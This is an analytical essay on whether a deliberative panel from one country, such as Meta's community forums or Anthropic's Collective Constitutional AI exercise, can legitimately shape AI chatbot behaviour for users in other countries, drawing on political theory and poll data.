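# Applying one population's deliberated verdict on AI behaviour to users in other countries and cultures

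## How a panel in one country comes to set rules for users in another

AI companies decide which requests their chatbots refuse, how the chatbots handle disputed questions and what they remember about each user. Since 2023 some companies have asked members of the public to help make these decisions. A company, often with academic partners, recruits several hundred people who resemble a country's population, gives them background material, has them discuss the matter and records what they think at the end. The participants come from one country or a handful, but the chatbot serves users almost everywhere. Someone in Jakarta may use a chatbot whose behaviour partly reflects what a group of Americans or Germans concluded, though nobody in Jakarta had a say. Whether that is acceptable, and what could replace it, is an open question.

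The country a panel is drawn from matters because people in different countries reach different conclusions. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should treat their users. One proposal was that chatbots should use additional data, such as a person's online activity, to personalise their replies. After a weekend of discussion, 65.0% of the Brazilian participants and 58.5% of the Spanish favoured it, compared with 43.4% of the Americans and 32.1% of the Germans, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). Half of the Germans opposed it. The discussion narrowed the gap between Brazil and Germany only slightly, from 37 percentage points to 33.

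Meta's assistant, Meta AI, had more than a billion monthly users by October 2025, according to Meta (2025). The plain average of the four national figures is just under 50%, so it doesn't settle what a single assistant should do for all of them. Applying the German answer everywhere would deny Brazilians a feature that most of them want, and applying the Brazilian answer would give Germans one that half of them reject.

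Where a personal setting is enough, there is little point in arguing over national rules. When the proposal required the user's permission, majorities of participants supported it in all four countries, from 58.4% in Germany to 83.2% in Brazil, though a quarter of the Germans still opposed it. Someone still has to choose the default, and Chang and colleagues interpret the results as a preference for keeping the feature off until users turn it on. A personal setting also doesn't help when the chatbot's answer could hurt someone other than the user.

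In January 2025 Meta announced that Meta AI would base recommendations on people's Facebook activity, starting in the United States and Canada, as gHacks reported in *Meta AI's New Features Make Recommendations More Personal Than Ever* (2025). The United States was one of the two countries where the proposal without a permission clause had failed to win a majority. In June 2026 Meta announced that activity outside businesses share with it, such as purchases, would also shape the assistant's replies. Meta chose which countries this change would cover, though accounts of its choice differ. Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses* describes a global change with a handful of countries left out, while eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) describes a start in the United States and several other countries.

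### What a deliberative poll produces

A panel is a group of ordinary people whom organisers choose to resemble a population and ask to deliberate. Scholars usually call it a "mini-public". A deliberated verdict is the conclusion a panel reaches after receiving information about a question and discussing it. The figures above come from one type of panel, the deliberative poll, in which members answer the same survey before and after they deliberate.

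A polling firm first surveys a sample of the population and asks who would be willing to take part. The answers to this survey become the "before" measurement. Those who join receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, then discuss the proposals in small groups (eight to ten people in Meta's forums, according to Meta). Each group agrees on questions, which experts who disagree with one another answer in a joint session. At the end, everyone fills in the survey again.

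The second survey is meant to estimate what the population would think if it had looked into the matter. An ordinary poll on a new technology includes many people who have no view. Before the 2023 forum, 14.1% of the German participants did not know whether chatbots built to give information should put predictable replies ahead of edgy ones. Afterwards, only 2.7% did not know, and the share who agreed that they should had risen from 63.2% to 75.0%.

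The result is a table of percentages for each country. The members do not have to agree, and they do not draft a recommendation, so someone else must decide how large a share counts as approval. They also rate each proposal separately, so they can favour proposals that conflict. Among the Brazilians, 65.0% favoured the use of online activity and 61.2% favoured standardised replies that rely on no user data, so at least a quarter must have favoured both. A company could therefore cite Brazilian support for either policy.

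### From a verdict to a chatbot's replies

A verdict has no effect until somebody uses it to change how the model or the software around it behaves. The first step is usually a written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its constitution. Both are public documents that describe how the company wants its models to behave. The next step is training. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a grader model selects whichever of two possible replies better fits a written principle, and training then makes replies of that kind more likely. A company can also leave the trained model unchanged and add instructions at deployment, as text that the model receives along with the user's message. Some verdicts don't involve the model's training at all. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the model from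 the whole product, which includes features such as memory, and the question about online activity is largely about the product.

A company trains a model and offers it in every country it serves, so a rule introduced in training reaches all users at once. A model's global default is the behaviour it shows every user unless something changes it. This may be a style that a user can change with a sentence, or a hard rule that no user can change. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that the rules of the Model Spec apply wherever the company deploys its models.

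Limiting a rule to one country takes extra work. A rule that changes the global default for users in one country is a country overlay. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, which relays reporting by the news site Semafor, the company was also adapting a version for the United Arab Emirates through further training. That version would use the local dialect and follow content restrictions in line with Emirati law and values, while the standard ChatGPT would stay available there with changes only where the law requires them. Somebody had to plan, build and pay for each of these versions, whereas a rule becomes global without anyone deciding that it should.

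### An early case: a thousand Americans and a constitution

The first well-documented attempt to train a language model on principles from the public drew on a single country. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The sample did not match the population in familiarity with generative AI, because after pilots produced off-topic contributions, the organisers admitted only people who had recently both talked about the technology and read news about it. Huang and colleagues doubted that this would bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had at least heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of a product is a much weaker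 condition than discussing the technology with friends or family in the past month, which gives some reason to doubt their conclusion.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. They did not talk to one another, so the exercise did not, strictly speaking, produce a deliberated verdict. Anthropic called it a deliberation process at the time, but Huang and colleagues list discussion between participants among the improvements they want.

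To choose among the statements, the researchers first let the software sort voters into opinion groups according to how they had voted. Two groups emerged. Each statement *s* then received a score, which Huang and colleagues call group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

The score multiplies the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees. A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.38. One with 90% and 80% scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions of the form "Choose the response that...".

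Multiplying in this way stops a large group from overriding a small one, but only if the small group is in the sample. The sample was American, so a statement's score would have been the same even if every German had disagreed with it. The method also drops statements that divide the people it does count. Among the statements that failed for lack of consensus, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists one that would have put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that would have put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The remaining statements were common ground between two groups of Americans, and the exercise had no means of testing whether anyone else would agree with them.

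Anthropic then trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and performed about as well as the other on language and mathematics. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts.

When Anthropic published the results of the public exercise in October 2023, Claude still relied on a constitution that employees had curated. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, according to *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). It asks the model to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles remained those that the company had published in May 2023. Developers in 159 countries could build on Claude 3 at its launch, according to AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), so a principle that a sample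 of Americans had approved came to influence replies to people across most of the world.

It is hard to imagine a public that would object to that sentence, so it is an easy test. Huang and colleagues acknowledged the wider problem, writing that the priorities of their sample "cannot claim to represent all people impacted" and that they had chosen the United States partly because several of the team lived there. That experiment is over, and Anthropic now treats *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, as the final authority on how Claude should behave.

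### Advice and rulings

Anthropic could adopt one principle and leave the rest because the exercise was advisory. A company treats an advisory verdict as one input among several and may follow all, part or none of it, whereas it commits in advance to carrying out a binding verdict.

Meta's forums are advisory as well, and panels that govern AI behaviour are, for now, mostly a proposal. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote that the 2023 forum complements what Meta hears from experts, academics and others. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits it with informing the company's approach to chatbot memory and helping a team choose a more neutral starting experience for AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* similarly describes a forum held in November 2025 with companies including Microsoft and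 PayPal as "public consultation". At OpenAI, public feedback feeds into the Model Spec, but its staff approve the final changes.

The question of foreign users still matters, because advice that ends up in a global default affects people abroad just as a ruling would. Meta counts it as an advantage that it can return to the 2023 results for many later product decisions, which extends the influence of 1,545 people to products and places they never discussed. With a binding verdict, someone would at least have to write down whose chatbots it covers, whereas staff applying advice can settle that quietly or without noticing.

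### Three possible answers

One option is to apply the same rule to every user of the assistant, whoever served on the panel. For example, the assistant might not use information about a user's online activity until the user gives permission, whether that user is in São Paulo or Berlin.

Country overlays would apply each panel's verdict in its own country. Personalisation from online activity could be on by default in Brazil and Spain and off by default in Germany and the United States. This would follow the four panels' verdicts, but most of the world has no verdict, so users there would still get a global default that someone else chose. It is also unclear whether people want a chatbot to adapt to them by country. Participants in the 2025 forum, from India and the United States, preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones, but they wanted agents to rely on what users tell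 them rather than make automatic inferences from location or language.

The remaining answer combines a shared minimum of rules that no country overlay may change with local variation above it. For instance, chatbots everywhere could be required to get a user's permission, while countries differed over what a chatbot may do with the data once the user has agreed. OpenAI already has a similar arrangement, with a minimum it set itself. Its localised versions may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and a short list of prohibitions, including one on mass surveillance, applies in every deployment.

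## Whether a verdict can bind people who had no part in it

Suppose a company makes the German panel's view of personalisation from online activity its global default. A woman in São Paulo who wanted the feature may ask why a few hundred Germans should decide this for her. She could argue that a panel's authority comes from representing a population, and that this panel has no authority over her because it didn't represent hers.

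A verdict has authority over a person if the fact that the panel reached it is itself a good reason to apply it to her, even when she disagrees, whereas she need only follow advice if it convinces her. The argument relies on the unstated assumption that a panel can gain authority over people only by representing them. But the verdict might bind her without anyone on the panel representing her if she had agreed in advance to accept whatever the Germans decided, or if a careful enough discussion could bind everybody.

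### Authority at home

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Lafont doubts that a panel has authority even over fellow citizens who did not sit on it. She objects to the proposal to let panels make binding decisions that no election or referendum has to confirm.

One defence of that proposal is that members have studied and discussed the question, so they should decide better than an inattentive public would. Lafont asks why, in that case, the members should resemble the population at all. Experts might do better. Organisers could exclude people with a likely bias, as courts do when they select jurors, or add foreigners if a wider range of views improved the result. A miniature of one nation is very unlikely to always be the best group for finding the right answer. This defence therefore can't justify giving a national panel authority abroad.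 If good deliberation were enough to bind people, a German panel could bind Brazilians, but so could any group that deliberated better, and nobody would have a reason to recruit ordinary Germans.

The other defence is that the members are like the rest of us, so they reach the conclusion we would have reached in their place. Lafont accepts that they are like us in being ordinary people without hidden agendas. But a panel that resembles a divided country will also be divided. The Germans in Meta's 2023 forum split over personalisation, although both camps went through the same process. A German who stayed at home can't tell from this which camp she would have joined. Deliberation also makes the members less like everyone else, which is the reason for holding it, so afterwards they can no longer claim to speak as the public.

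Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls what such a panel demands "blind deference", and distinguishes three senses of the phrase. Deference is politically blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make on reflection and with the relevant information. It is reflectively blind when she has no reason of any kind to defer, and informationally blind when she knows nothing about the issue. Only political blindness troubles Lafont. Someone who knows nothing about poverty relief can sensibly follow an organisation that shares her values. Someone who accepts whatever a majority decides, however, is like a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin.

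This test applies to each person individually, so national borders have no special significance. A Brazilian who is wary of data collection may have more in common with the German majority than many Germans do. But she would discover this only by looking at what the panel concluded and why, and Lafont points out that she would then be relying on her own judgment rather than the panel's.

James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll and one of the analysts of Meta's forums, replies that a society has to make collective decisions whether or not everyone has thought about them. Its government can follow what people think when they have paid little attention, or what they would think if informed. In a 2011 deliberative poll on pensions in Japan, which Fishkin gives as an example, 69% of the members initially supported a system in which each worker would have an individual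 invested fund. Support fell to 29% after deliberation because members did not want to carry the investment risk themselves. Fishkin likens the earlier figure to a jury's vote before the trial. Outsiders can examine the reason for the change, so no one has to follow the later figure blindly.

This is persuasive where a group has already committed itself to deciding together by majority. Germans have made that commitment with one another but not with Brazilians, so a Brazilian can accept that the poll shows what informed Germans would think and still have no reason to obey them.

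In Mongolia, a deliberative poll recommended changes to the constitution, and the country's elected authorities adopted some of them. A company that adopts a German panel's verdict has no mandate from voters in Germany or anywhere else. So even within Germany, representing the population isn't enough to give a panel authority, though it may be necessary. This gives the verdict no more authority abroad, and it puts Germans who weren't invited to take part closer to the position of the woman in São Paulo.

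### Which population should decide

She was not in the German sample, but it is less clear that the organisers were right to draw it from a population that excluded her. Political theorists call the question of who belongs to the group that decides the "boundary problem", after work by Frederick Whelan in 1983. Whelan thought that democratic theory could not solve it, because a vote on who may vote requires a list of voters, and a democratic decision about that list would require another vote. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, objects that this makes the problem unsolvable only if democracy is nothing more than a procedure. Song argues that democracy also rests on values such as equality, which can guide the choice of members. Meta's 2023 forum illustrates the circularity, because somebody chose its four countries before anyone deliberated, and the participants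 had no opportunity to add Indonesia.

Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes two leading answers to the question of who should have a say. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes everyone who must obey a rule. A less popular answer includes people who share national, social or cultural ties.

*The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces the all-affected principle to a maxim of Roman private law, that what touches all must be approved by all. It is hard to decide how far the principle extends. As Song recounts, *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) also identifies a circularity, since whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. Goodin avoids this by including everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible question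 might affect, which is virtually everyone in the world.

Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, finds this implausible and proposes a narrower version, in which a state should include the people who will feel the foreseeable consequences of decisions it has the legal authority and capacity to take. If the same principle is applied to an AI company, foreign users still qualify. The company chooses the countries where it offers its chatbot, so it can easily foresee where a global default will take effect.

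The organisers of Meta's forums endorse a similar idea. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that includes the Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the impulse behind deliberative democracy as the idea that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. Meta's October 2024 forum drew participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. By the organisers' own standard, users in every other country the policy reaches should have the same right.

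Under the all-subjected principle, whoever is subject to a coercive rule should have a say in it, but being affected by the rule is not enough. The reason, as Song explains it, is that coercion makes a person an instrument of someone else's will. The best-known dispute over how far this principle reaches concerns immigration. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argued that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so a state has no right to set them on its own. Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, answered that such controls prevent rather than coerce. Roughly, coercion forces people into a particular course of action, whereas prevention closes one option and leaves others open. Prevention may restrict freedom, but Miller argues that it need not undermine autonomy and that border controls give foreigners no democratic entitlement.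 Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, held to the original conclusion, arguing that a state coerces through the threats in its laws as well as through the acts of its guards, so a person can be subject to a border she never approaches.

In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin explains why, for most of history, theorists could ignore people abroad who were affected by decisions they had no part in. People used to deal most often, most deeply and most predictably with those who lived nearby, so a territory was a fair approximation of the group that needed common rules. States and businesses now change lives at a great distance, and states claim the right to prosecute foreigners for some acts abroad, such as counterfeiting their currency. Goodin suggests that distant people could vote only on the kinds of law that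 systematically affect them. This suits chatbots well, because a Brazilian could have a say in a chatbot's default settings without also voting on unrelated German laws, such as those on pensions.

Song would still draw the boundary around the territorial state. She argues that political equality needs institutions that protect equal rights, and enough solidarity for people to listen to one another and moderate their demands, and that these conditions exist in states. This is a strong objection to a world electorate with power over taxes and welfare, but a panel that spends a weekend on chatbot memory needs much less solidarity.

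If the all-affected principle is right, the woman in São Paulo belongs to the population that should decide a global default. Her complaint then becomes that the organisers sampled only part of that population, as if a single German state had voted on a federal law. A country overlay for Germany concerns a different public, which a German panel may represent quite well. The same percentages can therefore support a decision about the overlay but give very little support to one about the default.

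### Whether users can simply leave

A company can't fine or imprison a user who tries to get round its rules; at worst, it can close the account. A chatbot that declines a request leaves the user free to ask elsewhere, which is prevention in Miller's sense, and the refusal involves none of the state punishment on which Abizadeh's case depends. On either view, a chatbot's rules do not ordinarily subject users the way a law does. This changes when another authority backs the chatbot, for instance if a public office accepts applications only through it.

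A company might go further and argue that users agree to the rules by staying. Song considers a similar claim, that would-be migrants can avoid a state's coercion by not trying to migrate. She replies in part that many citizens never consented to their state's power either, so consent can't be what distinguishes insiders from outsiders. That reply is much weaker here, because nobody becomes a chatbot user by birth, as most people become citizens.

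How much the user's choice is worth depends on the alternatives. Leaving is realistic if another chatbot of similar quality works in her language, is legal and affordable where she lives, and follows a different rule. She also has to know about the rule, and she may never notice a default that affects which arguments a chatbot mentions. Leaving is harder if the chatbot has learned her habits over two years. Her employer may have chosen the product, or it may come built into the messaging app that her family uses. If rival companies all adopt one panel's verdict, she will be under the same rule after she switches.

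People who don't use the chatbot can still be harmed by it, and they can't protect themselves by closing an account. For example, someone's neighbour might ask it for a humiliating story about him.

Users don't gain a say in how an AI system behaves just because they can easily stop using it. Lafont observes that people who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy merely because they can revoke their decision later. Users who leave may put commercial pressure on a company, but this doesn't oblige the company to listen to reasons.

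The freedom to leave therefore does more to justify the company's decisions than to give the panel authority over users. Appealing to the foreign panel's authority doesn't help the company, whether leaving is easy or hard. If users can easily leave, the company hardly needs authority over them, any more than a newspaper needs authority over its readers to choose its tone. If they can't, the company does owe them a justification, but a panel from another country can't provide one by representing them.

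### Authority, evidence and proposal

People can, however, ask for an outside decision. In *Including the Unaffected*, Frazer defends giving a role to outsiders who have neither interests nor prior preferences in a matter. Such outsiders are impartial without the effort that parties to a dispute have to make, which is why courts want judges and jurors like them. Frazer thinks their participation is legitimate only if the people affected by the decision consent to it. Two religious communities that distrust each other might agree to let a panel from elsewhere settle how a chatbot should treat them both. But nobody in Brazil asked the Germans to decide, and Germans who use the same chatbot have their own interests in its global default.

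Without such an invitation, a foreign verdict can still count as evidence of what people conclude once they are informed, though other considerations can outweigh it. Some courts use foreign judgments this way. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed by minors, and the majority noted that no other country still officially allowed it. The judges said this confirmed a conclusion they had reached on American grounds but did not control the outcome.

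The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has defended citing foreign law by comparing it to science. Health officials facing a new disease study what researchers in other countries have established, and judges facing a hard question about rights can likewise learn from courts that have already worked on it. Waldron requires a consensus among many legal systems, so a single foreign ruling would not be enough. Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented in *Roper*, accused the majority of invoking foreign law only when it agreed with them. A company with results from several national panels could similarly cite only those it agreed with.

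Judges usually publish their reasons, so a court elsewhere can test them, but a table of percentages from a deliberative poll doesn't show why participants reached their verdict. CDDRL's summary of the 2024 forum describes which proposals participants preferred and leaves the analysis of their reasoning and arguments to future reports.

A verdict is good evidence for another country only if the reasons behind it apply there too. Suppose most of the Germans rejected personalisation because a chatbot might guess at an illness from someone's browsing. That reason would apply to Brazilians as much as to Germans. If the Germans were thinking of the East German secret police instead, their reason would apply less to Brazilians.

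For a verdict to apply elsewhere, the facts and the stakes also have to be similar. A chatbot that recognises irony in German may miss it in Javanese, so a German-speaking panel that relied on this ability would have judged a different product from the one Javanese speakers use. If a chatbot reveals a user's sexuality to somebody else, the user may face embarrassment in Berlin but prison in a country that punishes homosexuality. Institutions matter too, because panel members may accept a risky feature on the understanding that a regulator or a court will deal with abuses, and their approval then gives little reason to accept the feature where no such body exists.

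Several panels are better evidence than one if they could have gone wrong separately. About 900 people deliberated in Meta's 2024 forum, which CDDRL regards as five independent deliberations because the organisers recruited each country's participants independently. Overall, the participants preferred that users actively choose what an AI agent remembers, rather than leave this to a default or answer a single question once. A company can learn more about a sixth country from such a result than from any single panel. But all five groups considered the same proposals, so a badly worded proposal or an argument that nobody raised could have skewed all their verdicts in the same direction.

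A foreign verdict can also serve as a proposal. The company presents it to a panel in the user's own country, together with the majority and minority arguments, and the panel accepts, amends or rejects it. This takes less work than starting afresh, because the options and much of the briefing already exist. But whoever writes the draft may steer the discussion, and a panel that can only answer yes or no might approve a rule it would never have written. Its members therefore need the power to amend, and preferably some time to discuss the matter before they see the foreign answer. The company must also announce in advance what will happen after a rejection, because ratification is only a formality if the foreign rule stays in force regardless.

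Local ratification wouldn't satisfy Lafont, since most people in the country will have had no part in the local panel either. She would rather use panels to reopen public debate. When a panel's conclusion differs from public opinion, everyone else has a reason to reconsider the arguments, and minorities have evidence that their compatriots might change their minds. A foreign verdict can also draw attention to neglected arguments, but it gives a minority less direct evidence about its own compatriots.

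### A Danish rule in Indonesia, and the reverse

Suppose a Danish panel wants chatbots to write jokes about any religion on request, as long as the jokes don't incite hatred of believers, and a company applies this rule in Indonesia. The verdict has no authority there, because no Indonesian sat on the panel or asked the Danes to decide. Indonesians who dislike such jokes can avoid requesting them or stop using the chatbot, but this is of limited help because they can't stop other people from requesting the jokes and posting them.

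The Danish verdict is weak evidence on the central point because the stakes differ. Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017, whereas Indonesian courts can imprison people for insulting a religion. A Danish panel member who thinks a bad joke can at worst hurt feelings may be roughly right about Denmark, but an Indonesian who posts the same joke risks prosecution. Other parts of the Danish reasoning may transfer better, such as the idea that a chatbot should hold every religion to the same standard, which would matter to Indonesia's Christian and Hindu minorities.

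An Indonesian panel that received the rule as a proposal could keep the equal standard, add a warning about the law and exclude jokes about sacred figures. It could also remove the equal standard. Nearly nine in ten Indonesians are Muslim, as would be nearly nine in ten members of a representative panel. With the Danish draft in front of them, the members would at least have to discuss the equal standard.

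In the reverse case, an Indonesian panel wants chatbots to decline jokes about anything a religion holds sacred, and the company applies this rule in Denmark. The Danes have the same complaint about authority as the Indonesians had. They lose less in one respect, because being refused a joke doesn't put anyone at risk of prison, and Danes can still write their own. But a satirist loses a tool, and a person who has left a strict religious community may lose a way of talking about it.

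The Indonesian verdict would have some value as evidence, since people who live with religious tension may understand better than most Danes how mockery can aggravate it. In 2023, after a series of Quran burnings, the Danish parliament accepted one restriction in this area by banning the improper treatment of important religious texts in public. If the Indonesian rule were put to a Danish panel as a proposal, the members would hear arguments they might not think of themselves. Frazer cites the economist Amartya Sen for the general point that people from a different culture can help decision-makers question their own traditions and customs.

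Anyone who would apply the Danish rule abroad but not the Indonesian one, or the reverse, is relying on a belief about which rule is right rather than on the authority of panels, because both panels have the same claim to authority. That belief may be correct. Someone might argue that human rights protect satire, and Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, holds that democracy should leave some matters off the ballot even in an ideal world where everybody could vote. But the strength of such an argument doesn't depend on either panel's verdict.

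### Whether a foreign public is better than the company

Most countries have had no panel, but chatbots still have to behave in some way there. People who favour exporting verdicts can therefore argue that several hundred informed Germans are a better guide to a global default than a company's product team. This is a more modest claim than saying that Germans have authority over Brazilians.

A foreign panel's verdict is most plausibly better than the company's own choice where the company's interests conflict with those of its users. A company that sells advertising has a motive to collect data, and ordinary Brazilians and Germans do not share that motive. Lafont, despite her doubts about panels, agrees that random selection makes it hard for organised interests to capture them. On data collection, a foreign panel at least shares the users' interests. On jokes about religion, the company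 has less to gain from any particular answer, and its staff in Jakarta may know far more about Indonesian law and sensibilities than a panel in Copenhagen, so the company's own choice could easily be better.

The comparison also understates the company's role. The company influences which countries and questions a forum covers, and it decides which results to use, as Anthropic did after its American exercise. So the alternative to a company's own rule is often a foreign verdict that the company has selected. The company also has other options, such as surveying people in the country concerned, consulting local organisations or paying for a local panel. Meta's forum in India, Nigeria and three other countries shows that local panels are feasible well outside Europe and North America.

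A foreign verdict can even leave users worse off if the company presents it misleadingly. Lafont warns that panel members start out so similar to the public that people may overlook how far the members have moved away from it, and the panel can then usurp the public's voice. The danger is greater when that public lives in another country. Indonesians who dislike a company's own rule know to blame the company. If the company tells them that "the public" chose the rule, they may think the matter is settled, or that other Indonesians settled it. A company that relies on a foreign verdict because it has no local one should name the country the verdict came from, accept responsibility for choosing it and set a date by which a local panel will review it.

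## What a multi-country panel measures, and how its results become one verdict

A company that wants to hear from several countries can hold parallel national panels, which answer the same questions without meeting each other, or a transnational panel, whose members come from many countries and deliberate together. A Brazilian who wants chatbots to use her browsing history would discuss this with other Brazilians on a national panel, but on a transnational panel she may have to defend it to a German who finds the idea alarming.

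Parallel panels give the company one result per country, which it needs for country overlays and to find out whether countries disagree. But the panels don't reach a joint verdict, so someone has to combine their results, and the method used to combine them can change the overall verdict. A transnational panel reaches a joint verdict, which suits a decision about a global default, but it usually has too few members from any one country to show what people there think.

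Meta's forums on AI have used parallel national panels, though the publicity sometimes obscures this. Chang and colleagues write that readers should treat the 2023 forum as "four independent deliberations". Participants spoke only with people from their own country, in Portuguese, German, Spanish or English. Yet Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the same results in *Navigating the Future of AI*, whose subtitle describes them as the views of "the global public".

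### Six forums and the countries in them

Meta lists six forums since 2022, including the one it held with other companies.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation (pilot) | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32 countries | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | How chatbots should treat users | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
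| October 2024 | How AI agents should interact with users | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025 | AI agents (with other companies) | India, United States | 503 |
| November 2025 | AI wearables, such as smart glasses | India, United States | 550 |

The metaverse forum, about shared virtual spaces, had by far the widest reach. Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) says that the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began inside the British government, would host it for Meta and consult Stanford. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll* reports 32 countries and nine regions. An even spread of participants would have put about 200 in each country, enough for a rough national estimate. Regional figures need more care, because 70% support in one country and 30% in its neighbour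 can average out to an even split.

The four forums on AI have covered far fewer countries, nine in all, with a little under a third of the world's population. The organisers also changed the topics from year to year, so comparing Germans with Nigerians means comparing answers to differently framed questions, asked a year apart.

Meta selected the four countries in the 2023 forum, all of which had many Meta users. That is a reasonable way to choose markets for research, but it gives no statistical basis for generalising to other countries.

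Meta had less control over the 2025 forum on agents, which Stanford convened with Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions checked the briefing materials for balance. The Collective Intelligence Project also contributed findings from its own international surveys, according to its post *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced another industry-wide forum for 2026 with more companies, but its results do not appear to be public as of early December 2026.

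### Who took part in 2023

For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in the four countries, all of whom had already volunteered to answer its surveys. Of these, 5,476 said they were interested in a weekend of online discussions and agreed to share their email addresses. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the rest as a control group.

1,545 people took part, which was 38.9% of those invited and a little over 9% of everyone YouGov interviewed. Turnout among those invited ranged from 31.7% in Brazil to 44.0% in Spain. The organisers had planned for only 200 people per country and got nearly twice as many, but a larger sample doesn't remove any bias caused by differences between the people who took part and those who didn't.

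YouGov tried to correct for this by weighting. If young men made up 5% of the participants and 10% of the population, each young man's answers would count roughly double. The weights accounted for age, gender and education, and also for race in the United States. Chang and colleagues conclude that the participants were highly representative and that the results apply to each country's general population.

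That conclusion seems too strong, because none of those weights corrects for an interest in technology. Before the discussions began, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Huang and colleagues noted that only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT seven months earlier. The forum probably attracted more users than a random sample would have contained, although chatbots spread quickly that year and "similar chatbots" is a broad category. Chang and colleagues found that non-users were generally more cautious and much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. Too many users would therefore make a country look more permissive than it is, though the two groups' views moved closer together during the discussions.

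The control group served a different purpose. Its members answered both surveys without deliberating, and 1,108 of them completed the second. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the discussions from the effect of anything else that happened between the surveys, such as news about AI:

$$\text{effect}=(P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

Here *P* is support among participants and *C* is support in the control group. If support rises by eight points among participants and by three in the control group, the discussions account for about five points of the participants' rise. Chang and colleagues report that the 2024 forum had 1,033 people in its control group, more than the number who deliberated.

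In 2023, however, the organisers drew the control group from the same 5,476 people who had said they were interested. The comparison can show that deliberation changed volunteers' minds, but not that volunteers started out like everyone else. Comparing volunteers with the 10,868 people who took the first survey and expressed no interest would be a better test, though those people had also chosen to join YouGov.

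This kind of selection might matter less if it worked the same way in every country, because the gaps between countries would stay roughly intact, but it may have worked differently. The German participants were 51.6 years old on average and the Brazilians 38.7. Brazil does have a younger population, but online volunteers in a country with patchier internet access may also differ more from their compatriots than German volunteers do. Some of the difference between the Brazilian and German verdicts could come from who volunteered.

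### Putting people from many countries in one discussion

The best-known transnational panel is the Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed the climate crisis around the time of the COP26 summit in Glasgow. Its organisers picked 100 points on a world map by lottery, weighted towards densely populated places. Local organisations near each point recruited candidates, and a second lottery chose 100 members who together roughly matched the world's population in characteristics such as age, gender and education. They met online over several weeks.

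A panel like this can't produce national results. If organisers fill 100 seats by a lottery weighted by population, a country with a share *q* of the world's people has a $(1-q)^{100}$ chance of getting no seat. That chance is about 55% for Spain, which has 0.6% of the world's people, about 37% for Germany, and about 7% even for Brazil.

Members of a transnational panel can answer one another. In the 2023 forum, Brazilians who wanted a chatbot to use their online activity never exchanged reasons with the Germans, half of whom objected. The remaining gap of 33 percentage points may come from different values or from the four groups having had different conversations. Parallel panels can't distinguish between these explanations. A transnational panel could, if organisers surveyed its members before and after, although agreement in a mixed group is ambiguous too. The members may have persuaded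 one another, or the most confident and best-educated may have worn the others down.

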